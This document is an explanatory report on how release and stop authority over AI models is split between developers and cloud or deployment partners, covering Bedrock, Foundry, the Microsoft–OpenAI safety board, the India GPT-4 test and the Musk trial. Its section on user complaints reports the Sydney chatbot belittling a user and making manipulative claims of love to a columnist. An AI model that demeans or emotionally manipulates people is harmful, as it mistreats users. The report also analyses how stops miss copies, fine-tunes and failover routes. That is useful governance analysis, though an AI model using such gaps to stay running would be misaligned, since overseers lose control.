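# Who may release or stop an AI system: dividing the authority between developers and their deployment partners

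## What has to be decided when two companies control one AI system?

A large AI model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the software that runs them. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model, and often the company that trained it is not the only one with a copy. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, sells them through its own service, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), which is Amazon's cloud business, and through Microsoft. Other companies build Claude into their own products.

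The developer of a model is the company that trains it and normally owns the rights to it. A deployment partner is another organisation that hosts the model, builds it into a product or runs it for its own users. Release authority is the recognised right to decide that a model, a version or a feature may go to a given group of users. Stop authority is the recognised right to suspend, restrict or withdraw a model that is already available. A company that does all the work itself has both kinds of authority, but when two companies share the work, someone has to divide the authority between them or leave it unclear who holds it.

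Suppose a developer learns that its newest model, after a certain series of harmless-looking requests, will write working code for attacks on hospital networks. The model has been on sale for a month. It runs on the developer's own service, on a cloud company's servers in a dozen regions, and inside an accounting product whose maker trained the model further on its own data. The developer's engineers can shut down their own service within minutes. To stop the cloud company's copy, they have to call someone there, who may want to see evidence, may have customers who depend on the model, and may be unsure whether the developer has the right to order a shutdown. The developer may not know that the accounting product exists.

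### The decisions that need an owner

"Stopping the model" covers several decisions, and two companies could quite sensibly give them to different owners. With the release decisions that come before them, there are six to allocate:

- First release: may the model go to users at all, to which users, and on what conditions?
- Release of a new version or feature: does the original approval cover an updated model, or a new power such as running code?
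- Restriction: should the model stay up with fewer users, lower limits or certain requests blocked?
- Suspension: should the model go off for now, on the expectation that it will return?
- Withdrawal: should the model come off the market for cause?
- Resumption: is the fault mended well enough to bring the model back, and who judges the evidence?

Retirement, the scheduled end of a model's service, is less contentious. Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on AI models, follows the developer's timetable for retiring Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

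Even a model's first release can involve separate decisions by the two companies. On June 9, 2026, AWS announced Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model for general use, on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many developers' models. Anthropic made it a condition that AWS keep all traffic to the model for 30 days. AWS decided how quickly to open the model to its customers' accounts, and did so gradually, partly according to how much they already used Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* describes the same division in general terms, leaving the access criteria for each Claude model to Bedrock.

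New versions and features reach customers faster by some routes than by others. Anthropic runs one service itself and sells it through AWS, separately from Bedrock. According to Anthropic's guide to that service, *Claude Platform on AWS*, new models typically arrive there on the same day as on Anthropic's own interface, whereas features on Bedrock follow Bedrock's release schedule. A slower route gives the partner time to examine a risky feature, but it would presumably also delay a repair that ships as a new version.

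Restriction should be listed as a separate decision because two companies that disagree about a shutdown may still agree to restrict the system. Fable 5 went on sale with a restriction already in place. According to AWS, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. The developer with the hospital problem might likewise ask the cloud company to block one kind of request and keep everything else running. Someone would then have to be responsible for judging whether the block is good enough.

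The same judgement has to be made again before a stopped system resumes. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese technology company Classmethod, reports that Fable 5 returned to Bedrock on July 1, 2026, after an interruption of about three weeks. By then the US government had lifted the export controls that caused the interruption, and Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests) that blocked a reported way round the safeguards in more than 99% of cases. Somebody had to decide that this figure was sufficient, and an agreement that covers only the stop does not settle who makes that decision.

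### The right to stop and the ability to stop

Stop authority is the right to stop an AI system, which is different from the technical ability to stop it through access to the servers, the login system or the switch that routes requests. On a developer's own service the same people have both, so the difference hardly matters. It matters a great deal on Bedrock, where one company may have the right and another the ability.

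According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each AWS region where Bedrock operates. After a developer delivers its model to AWS, Bedrock puts a complete copy of the developer's software for training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests) in that account. Developers cannot access these accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic confirms that its staff cannot access the infrastructure on which Bedrock runs Claude.

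So the developer in the example cannot log in to Bedrock and turn its model off, and must ask AWS to do it, whatever its rights. The public record contains one clear instance. When Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access", according to Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. That wording matches the technical documentation, but it doesn't show whether AWS could have refused, because a government order prompted the request.

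A company may also be able to stop a system without clearly having the right to. AWS operates the copy and could presumably shut it down over the developer's objection, but whether it is allowed to depends on the contract. The power AWS openly claims is over its customers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model, or to Bedrock as a whole, if the customer breaks the applicable terms or does not answer inquiries.

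The developer keeps some influence over a copy it cannot access. According to Anthropic, a Bedrock customer can ask AWS to raise its allowance for Claude to 5 million input tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one), but a request for more also needs Anthropic's approval. Anthropic also requires human review of some traffic before AWS may offer certain models, and AWS consults the developer before exempting a customer from data retention on those models, according to AWS's *Data retention*. The developer sets these conditions in advance, and they would not help much on the Friday evening.

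### Four ways to run the same model

The gap between the right to release or stop a model and the ability to do so depends on who runs it. There are four common arrangements, and a single model can be in all of them at once.

The simplest case is the developer's own service. Anthropic runs Claude, signs up the customers, sets their limits and looks for misuse. To stop a version or bring back the previous one, it needs cooperation only from whoever rents it the computers.

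In a cloud marketplace, the cloud company sells access and the developer still operates the model. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, AWS checks the customer's identity, applies the customer's access rules and sends the bill, while Anthropic runs the model, sets the rate limits and processes the prompts. AWS also says that Anthropic operates this service when comparing it with Bedrock, which AWS operates itself. Anthropic explains that each request first goes to an AWS gateway, which obtains a signed token and forwards the request to Anthropic. Both companies therefore handle every request, and either could block it. Customers also accept Anthropic's terms and usage policy directly, so Anthropic has a relationship with them that it doesn't automatically have with Bedrock customers.

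Microsoft Foundry belongs in the same group. Customers choose between Claude "Hosted on Anthropic" and Claude "Hosted on Azure" (Azure is Microsoft's cloud). Anthropic operates the service under both options, although the Azure label could suggest that Microsoft does, and the choice only settles whose infrastructure the service runs on. Under the Azure option, prompts and replies that Anthropic's safety systems flag stay in storage on Azure, where Anthropic can review them, and the scores from its safety classifiers go to Anthropic's own systems outside Azure. Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface through which requests arrive, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, its documentation and question site. That still allows Microsoft to refuse a customer access.

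Bedrock is the main example of a service in which a cloud company operates its own copy of a model. AWS serves the model, manages the quotas and processes the data. Customers can also cut off their own access. AWS re:Post's *Configuring Bedrock foundation model access in GovCloud*, a guide to the AWS regions for US government work, explains that customers can give up access to most models, but have to write a policy that blocks calls to some, including Amazon's own Titan and Nova.

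Which companies can see misuse on Bedrock has changed during 2026, and this affects who can stop it, because a company can hardly stop misuse it does not know about. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that prompts and replies stayed inside AWS for models before Fable 5. Anthropic could still learn something indirectly, because an earlier edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share classifier metrics, but no content, with developers.

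Fable 5 reversed the rule. Customers had to let AWS send their prompts and replies to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, and no other setting would work. AWS said Anthropic required this because some patterns of misuse do not show in a single exchange. That is a good reason, and it applies to any developer whose model runs on someone else's cloud. The objections were also serious. InfoQ quoted the security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between customers and developers, and a German practitioner who called the rule a "deal breaker".

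AWS has since taken over the review. Under the terms on its current abuse-detection page, it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated classifiers on it, and may have its own staff look at what they flag. Some eligible customers are exempt from retention until the end of 2026. The old sharing mode still unlocks Fable 5, but it now leads to the same retention and review by AWS, which states that it does not currently share customers' content with developers. This change answers the privacy complaint, but the developer, which knows the model best, no longer reads the raw evidence of its misuse on Bedrock and has to rely on AWS to recognise and report problems.

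In the remaining arrangement, the customer controls the environment where the model runs. Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, says its newer installations can serve models from graphics processors in the customer's own cluster. Customers have even more control when a model's weights are published. Anyone can download a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and run it on rented or private machines, and the developer then has no way to shut that copy down. A cloud company that rents out the machines could shut them down, but the customer could start its copy again elsewhere.

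The table lists the control points. Its rollback column is partly inferred from who operates the model, because Anthropic's comparison of its AWS services has a row for release schedules but none for rollback. An operator can also return to an earlier version only if it has kept one.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can cut traffic | Who can revoke a customer's access | Who can roll back a version | Who sees misuse |
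|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service (Claude API) | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Marketplace, developer operates (Claude Platform on AWS; Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Developer, in some cases on the cloud company's infrastructure | Developer at the model; cloud company at the login | Either company | Developer | Developer, less so where a customer has arranged for no data retention |
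| Cloud company operates its own copy (Amazon Bedrock) | Cloud company has a working copy; developer keeps its own | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, probably with a version that the developer supplied | Cloud company |
| Customer's environment (published weights on the customer's machines) | Customer, and anyone else with a copy | Customer | Customer, for its own users | Customer | Customer, if it looks |

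Two services that look almost identical to a buyer can be in different rows. A company that buys "Claude on AWS" may be using Anthropic's servers or Amazon's, and whom it should call in an emergency depends on which.

### Why copies survive a stop made elsewhere

A stop applies to one copy of a model in one place. Bedrock has a separate deployment account in each region, so AWS has to stop a model in every region to stop it completely, even if a single command can do this. Bedrock also serves Claude through two entry points, and Anthropic lists some models as available through only one of them. Anyone who wants to confirm that a model is off needs to know every region and entry point that serves it.

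Customised versions of a model are harder to stop or repair. A customer can fine-tune a base model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The result behaves differently and has its own name and access rules. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* lists one permission for creating a custom model and another for deploying it. A rule that blocks the base model by name may therefore miss the customised versions. Repairing the base model does not change them either, because they started from the old weights, and they may well have inherited the fault. Somebody has to find each one and stop or retrain it.

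AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* describes how a company can block DeepSeek models across all its AWS accounts, but warns that the method does not apply to models imported into Bedrock as custom models or run directly on rented Amazon servers. The block therefore misses some copies even when the company that wants to stop the models owns the accounts, and a developer that does not control those accounts is in a weaker position.

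It may also be hard to tell which model a product contains. Anthropic notes that customers on Foundry can give a Claude deployment any name they like, and their software then calls it by that name. A search of the software for the model's official name could therefore find nothing. People who use the product may never have heard of the model, so they will not connect a public warning about it with their accounting program.

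Products can also bypass a stop without anyone intending it. Anthropic's marketplace service on AWS uses separate computing capacity from Bedrock and from Anthropic's own interface, and Anthropic tells customers that they can run on more than one platform and switch when one fails. This is a sensible protection against outages, but a program that switches platforms after any error will also switch after a safety stop. If the developer shuts down its own service on Friday evening and the cloud company waits until Monday to decide, some of the dangerous traffic will move to the cloud company's copy over the weekend.

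## How did the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI work, and where did it fail?

Two companies that share an AI system can avoid some disputes by reviewing each model together before anyone uses it. Microsoft and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, jointly created the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to do this. In 2022, about a year after the companies set up the board's procedures, Microsoft gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to search users in India without completing the required review.

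Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to want a joint safety board, because an unfinished model could reach the public through either company, and OpenAI controlled only one of these routes. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 in return for the right to use its technology in the Bing search engine, the Copilot assistant and the Azure cloud, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report that draws on Forbes. OpenAI also developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers.

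### What Microsoft disclosed about the board

Much of what is public about the procedure comes from Microsoft's (2023) paper on its safety policies, written for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021, when no law or public commitment required them. That deserves some credit, because ChatGPT did not yet exist and few people outside the field were asking for such reviews.

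A model that reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggered a review, needed that review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use in a partner's product or service. Staff wrote up how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks, drawing on Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. The write-up covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where these seemed appropriate. The board's review of this material also included "model capability discovery", a search for what the model could do.

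Microsoft then carried out its own review of the model inside a product. This makes sense because a product can have safeguards that the bare model lacks. Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, had content filters, standing instructions to the model and a limit on conversation length, and nobody can test those properly until the product exists. But it also meant that Microsoft ran the last check before its own launches. Microsoft describes this review as independent and mentions no role in it for OpenAI.

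Microsoft's description of the board does not name its members, although the same paper names Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as co-chairs of the company's internal Responsible AI Council. The description includes no voting rule and no way to settle a disagreement between the companies. It mentions the capability thresholds without stating them, so an outsider cannot tell which models should have gone to the board.

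It is also unclear whether the board could block a release. Microsoft describes the board's work as a "review" and does not mention approval. A two-approval rule would require both parties to consent to a release, but if only a review was required, Microsoft could submit a model, listen to OpenAI's objections and launch the product anyway. Many later accounts assume that the board had to give its approval, and perhaps it did, but Microsoft's paper doesn't establish this. The paper describes a check before release and does not give the board authority to stop a system after release.

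Even the trigger for a review is open to interpretation. "Downstream deployment" ordinarily covers putting a model into a public search engine, even for a trial. But software companies often treat a limited trial as part of development, and somebody at Microsoft may have thought that a test in one country did not count. This is a guess, but a single sentence defining a test on members of the public as a release would have ruled out that interpretation.

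### Three episodes that are easy to confuse

Press reports often merge three events involving safety reviews at OpenAI. One was a test in India, for which Microsoft was responsible. The other two concern what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors and what he told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer.

| Episode | When | Who decided or gave the assurance | Who knew |
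|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in Bing in India | 2022 | Microsoft | Some people at OpenAI, reportedly; the director Tasha McCauley learned of it from an employee |
| Approval of GPT-4 features | Late 2022 | Altman, to OpenAI's directors | The directors, once they looked into it |
| Review of GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman, to Murati | Murati, after she asked OpenAI's head of legal |

The three episodes show different things about shared authority. In India, a deployment partner released a model before the joint process had finished. In the other two cases, people inside the developer could not rely on what their chief executive told them about a review. Better control over Microsoft's servers would have helped in India but not in the other two cases.

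### The test in India

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 under the code name Sydney, at first with earlier models. In 2022 it tried an early GPT-4 there through Bing, months before OpenAI released GPT-4 publicly in March 2023. The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman. It draws on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian outlet's summary of the article. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Users did not know they were trying an unreleased model.

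OpenAI's directors heard about the breach in India by accident. *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes the New Yorker's account. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and then a director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

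Microsoft decided to run the test, though neither account names the person who made the decision. Who at OpenAI knew, and when, is less clear. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time. These statements could both be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if OpenAI objected to a plan and did not hear that Microsoft had gone ahead. If the New Yorker is right that Altman "neglected" to mention the test, he must have known about it by the time of the board meeting, but the quoted passage doesn't explain when or how he found out. The timing affects how much of the failure was his, because he could have chosen to keep the breach from his directors only after he learned of it.

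The model's name also differs between accounts. The New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes refers to an early version of ChatGPT, while thezvi and Madhyamam both call it GPT-4. This matters because Microsoft's denial depended on which model the test had used.

In June 2024, the New York Times reported complaints about safety from current and former OpenAI employees. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that GPT-4 was not involved in the Indian tests. Microsoft later confirmed, apparently that same month, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article of April 2026, which is probably almost two years too late. If so, Microsoft had already admitted the testing before the New Yorker article, which added detail about OpenAI's directors.

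Microsoft had also made two earlier statements that were accurate but incomplete, and could mislead. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that in February 2023 Microsoft spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston described Sydney as the code name of a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company began testing in India in late 2020. This fairly described how the tests began but left out the model that Microsoft added in 2022. On October 26, 2023, Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had used the joint review process for several frontier models (the most capable models of their time), including GPT-4. They may well have reviewed GPT-4 before its main release, but a reader of that statement would not have guessed that members of the public had used an early version before the review was complete.

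Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety, thought the India model itself posed little risk, and she is probably right. The known complaints concern rudeness and false statements, and the full version of GPT-4 went on general sale a few months later. The missed review was still needed. If a partner may skip a review whenever it thinks a model is safe, the review adds nothing to the partner's own opinion, and the two companies won't discover their disagreement until they are dealing with a model that one of them considers dangerous.

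The newsletter thezvi argues that the test had a lasting effect because it helped put the idea of Sydney into later models' training data. This is hard to assess, because newspapers around the world covered Sydney after the main Bing launch in 2023 and the name would have entered the training data anyway. Still, withdrawing a model does not remove what people have already published about it, which is a modest argument for reviewing a model before release.

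The episode fits a pattern seen elsewhere between cloud companies and developers, in which having the right to control a system is different from being able to control it. Microsoft had the model and the search engine, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the software required OpenAI's sign-off before the test could start. OpenAI could give advice, but Microsoft's description of the board doesn't make clear whether OpenAI also had a right to refuse.

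### Complaints from users, and the launch of Bing Chat

Some of the Indian users reported problems. On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude after she compared it to a robot. When she said she might report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen to her and that "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Mollman. Another user wrote that the bot should be "removed or fixed completely", Semafor reported. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping company Nomic who drew attention to Gupta's post, thought Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia.

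These posts are weaker evidence about GPT-4 than they may appear. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not independently confirm that the replies were authentic, although they resemble what American users saw a few months later. It is also unclear which model produced the replies, since Sydney had run on earlier models too, though the date is consistent with the 2022 test.

Microsoft's customer service representative on the forum did not understand the users' complaints and asked one of them whether it was a Bing issue. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. So the complaints apparently never reached the executive in charge of the product, and it is hard to see how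 they could have reached a joint safety board. Even a board with full authority to stop the test would have needed to know about them.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Within days it was producing the same kind of reply in the United States as a chatbot Microsoft had already run in India. The New York Times put on its front page a conversation in which Bing told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott had a point, because testers will never have as many odd conversations as the public does. But the Indian chatbot had already been used outside the lab, and Microsoft's own support forum contained a report of this behaviour.

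Before Bing Chat launched, OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft to be cautious about putting its early model into Bing and mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Roach summarises this Wall Street Journal report in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* and concludes that Microsoft seems to have ignored the warning. That may be too strong, because Microsoft could have considered the warning and decided that a limited preview was an adequate response. Microsoft says it tested the model extensively with OpenAI and released Bing Chat in stages so that it could deal with problems before more people had access.

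On either reading, a warning is weaker than a refusal, and Roach's summary does not mention any attempt by OpenAI to block the launch. OpenAI may have had no right to block it, or it may have had the right and preferred not to use it against its largest investor. We cannot tell which from the public evidence. It is also unclear whether the joint board reviewed GPT-4 before the Bing preview, because Microsoft includes the model among those that went through the process but gives no date.

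The companies' commercial interests probably made the problem worse. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, Microsoft employees complained about their restricted access to OpenAI's models and worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. The two companies were selling the same technology, sometimes to the same customers. A partner can then mistake a developer's safety objection for an attempt to delay a competitor, while the developer sees the partner's impatience as recklessness, whatever either side intends. A joint board without a published rule for resolving disagreements has little to help it settle a dispute when the two sides suspect each other's motives.

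When the bad replies became news, Microsoft limited the number of exchanges a user could have with Bing, its own product, because it had found that very long conversations confused the model. It later relaxed the limit gradually. The reports mention no joint decision about the limit or when to relax it.

### What Altman told the directors about GPT-4

The second episode took place inside OpenAI. In late 2022, Altman assured the company's directors that several GPT-4 features had passed their safety review. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for proof and found that some had not been approved.

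The complaint here is that directors received a false account of which approvals existed. That account would have been just as false if no feature had been released, so the complaint is separate from the India test, in which Microsoft put a model in front of users. Reports tend to combine the two because both involve GPT-4, the same directors and roughly the same months.

Approval has to apply to something specific. GPT-4 could pass a review as a model that answers questions and still need another review before customers could train it further or let it take actions for them. If people simply call GPT-4 "approved", they may assume the approval covers features that nobody has examined. Microsoft's description of the joint board leaves the same ambiguity, since it gives thresholds for models and does not mention features.

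The error may have been an honest mistake. An executive with several applications before a review panel could confuse a pending one with an approved one, particularly if he expects them all to succeed. Altman's critics see a pattern of deception. The New Yorker drew on documents assembled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. These include the allegation that Altman misled people about safety requirements, according to the article as quoted by thezvi. The reporters caution that neither collection contains conclusive proof, and that each alleged deception might not amount to much on its own.

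The practical damage for OpenAI's directors was the same on either reading. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial company, which its directors were supposed to oversee. McCauley testified in 2026 that this structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Directors with such doubts could not have relied on the joint safety board to catch a problem either, because they heard about its work through the same chief executive.

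### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. While Murati was preparing its launch, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, then in charge of legal matters, and his account did not match Altman's. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, a French report on her video testimony, names both the model and Kwon. When a lawyer asked Murati whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

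Murati was unusually well placed to know. She supervised OpenAI's engineering, research, product and safety teams and was its main contact for the partnership with Microsoft, as Antena 3 reports. She had helped to negotiate three agreements between the companies. She especially needed a correct answer about the review because she had to prepare the model and deal with Microsoft.

The reports are vague about which body Altman meant. Harrison Dupré calls it an internal safety board, and KultureGeek calls it OpenAI's safety committee. It was probably the joint Deployment Safety Board. If so, OpenAI's lawyers were supposedly deciding whether a review shared with Microsoft applied, which is strange no matter who was telling the truth. They could certainly advise on what the rule meant, but it is much less clear that they could excuse OpenAI from a joint procedure, and Microsoft would have had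 some reason to object if they did.

GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of a model that had already been reviewed, and a careful lawyer could argue either way about whether a variant crosses a capability threshold again. A company that updates its models every few weeks cannot repeat the full procedure for every small change. But whether a variant needs a new review then has to be settled by a written rule, or by a written decision from someone entitled to make it. Here a senior executive had only a colleague's report of what the lawyers had said, and she discovered it was unreliable by asking them herself.

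Some of the coverage goes further than this testimony supports. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Murati's testimony, as the two reports describe it, supports the second claim but does not establish that the model was released without a review. She discovered the discrepancy while preparing the launch, when there may still have been time for one.

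Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on non-profits, who testified for Musk. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. This is a reasonable principle and close to the best answer to the point that the India model did little harm. But Schizer was not a witness to the facts, and his opinion assumed that Molo would prove them. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case.

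### What the trial did and did not decide

Much of this became public through Musk's lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI itself and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The central question was whether OpenAI and its executives had wrongly turned the organisation into a profit-seeking company and misled Musk (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). Musk claimed that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. Safety reviews came up mainly as evidence about how OpenAI's leaders behaved and whether Altman could be trusted.

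The witnesses had direct knowledge, but few of them were neutral. Toner and McCauley, who described the decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023, lost their board seats when he returned a few days later, as Fortune (2026) reported. Murati had left to start a competing AI company, although she had supported Altman's return during the crisis. Campbell left after OpenAI dissolved the team she worked on. Musk owns a competitor. None of this means the testimony was false, and Kwon, whom Murati named, could confirm or contradict her account. The evidence about the India test depends less on the witnesses, because Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after first denying it.

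Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of Musk's company xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Microsoft's lawyer questioned Schizer's expertise, on the grounds that he knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. None of these replies explains why an early GPT-4 reached users in India before its review, or what the lawyers had actually said about GPT-4 Turbo.

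The closing arguments focused on the charitable claims. OpenAI's side argued that no evidence showed Musk had attached restrictions to his donations, while Musk's lawyers returned to Altman's dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's directors had not trusted him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury then rejected the lawsuit, Tabios (2026) reported on May 19 in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

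The jury did not have to decide whether Altman and Microsoft were at fault over the safety reviews, so the verdict does not clear them. It could have found that OpenAI owed Musk nothing whether or not it believed Murati's testimony. The three episodes therefore still have to be judged on the evidence. Microsoft has admitted that the India test used GPT-4. The evidence on the feature approvals is the account given by the directors' side, and the evidence on the GPT-4 Turbo dispute is mainly Murati's sworn testimony.

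### Does the board still exist?

It isn't clear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets. In October 2023 Microsoft described it as a working body and expected its process to change over time. Since then the companies have revised their agreements, and OpenAI has set up its own safety committee. Either change could have replaced the joint board, but neither company appears to have announced its end. The public cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI must now agree before Microsoft adds an OpenAI model to a product.

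## Why do unwritten understandings about release and stopping fail?

Two companies can work for years with an unwritten understanding, a shared expectation about who may release or stop a model that isn't recorded in any binding document. While they agree on each decision, it hardly matters who makes it. Problems start when they first disagree about a model. By then, each company may remember the understanding differently and have a commercial reason to prefer its own version. Microsoft and OpenAI may have had binding rules for their safety board that they never published, but the disputes that became public were about points that a clear written rule could have settled.

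### How an understanding breaks down

Partners who agree to review every release together may not mean the same thing by a release. The test in India and GPT-4 Turbo raised the questions of whether a trial counts and whether a new version does. Public promises have the same weakness. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), lawmakers who objected to a late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Earlier that year, OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", and OpenAI's reasoning models did outperform it on many benchmarks. That use of "frontier" is defensible, but OpenAI was interpreting its own promise. The lawmakers' definition would have covered the test in India, though probably not a private trial with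 a partner's business customers.

Two companies may also agree that both must be comfortable with a launch without settling whether that means the safety team, the product manager or the chief executive. In practice the decision then falls to whoever controls the launch. This can happen even inside one company. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But if she is right, the directors expected to hear about a major release, and the people who released ChatGPT did not think they had to tell them.

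Sometimes each company assumes that the other has checked. Anthropic tested its models' hacking abilities in environments provided by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and states that neither knew of the faulty configuration until a review in July. The earliest incident dates from April, so the false assumption lasted about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have found the fault by reading the test records more thoroughly. Although this was a test, a release could easily go wrong in the same way if the developer assumes that the partner has tested the product's filters and the partner assumes that the developer has tested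 the model.

People also change jobs. Mira Murati, for example, was OpenAI's main contact for the partnership with Microsoft until she left. Whoever takes over such a role receives the documents but no record of what was agreed by phone. A new manager at the partner may read the contract, find no duty to consult anyone and launch the model in good faith.

Unwritten understandings also fail when the two sides interpret silence differently. A partner might email the developer a launch date, hear nothing for two weeks and go ahead. The developer's safety staff may never have seen the email, or may have thought the partner would wait for an answer. If the developer let the last five updates pass without comment, the partner has some reason to think no answer means yes.

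Objecting becomes harder as the launch gets closer. By then the partner has bought advertising and promised customers a date, and the developer may depend on the partner for money or computers. The developer may therefore only give a warning when it would rather refuse. An unwritten right to refuse is especially hard to use, because the developer must first argue that the right exists.

### What a court would make of "we always ask you first"

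Suppose a cloud company signs a contract that allows it to offer a developer's models to its customers. During the negotiations, the cloud company's head of product says of new versions, "We always ask you first," but the contract doesn't include this. A year later the cloud company launches an updated model without asking, and the developer sues.

Before any special doctrine applies, the developer has to show that the head of product's statement, "We always ask you first," was a promise to wait for the developer's consent. It may only describe a habit, and even a promise to ask would not oblige the partner to accept the answer. If the judge does treat it as a promise to wait for consent, the result depends on when the head of product made it and partly on which country's law governs the contract.

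A promise made before signature is usually covered by an entire-agreement clause, in which the parties declare that the document is their whole agreement and replaces earlier promises. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), Lord Sumption quoted an earlier judge, who said such clauses stop a party from "threshing through the undergrowth" of the negotiations for a remark to sue on. An English court would therefore probably give the head of product's remark no contractual force. The developer's best hope would be to prove a separate agreement with its own consideration (something of value given in return). If the developer had cut its price specifically to obtain the promise, most standard clauses would not stop it from enforcing that promise.

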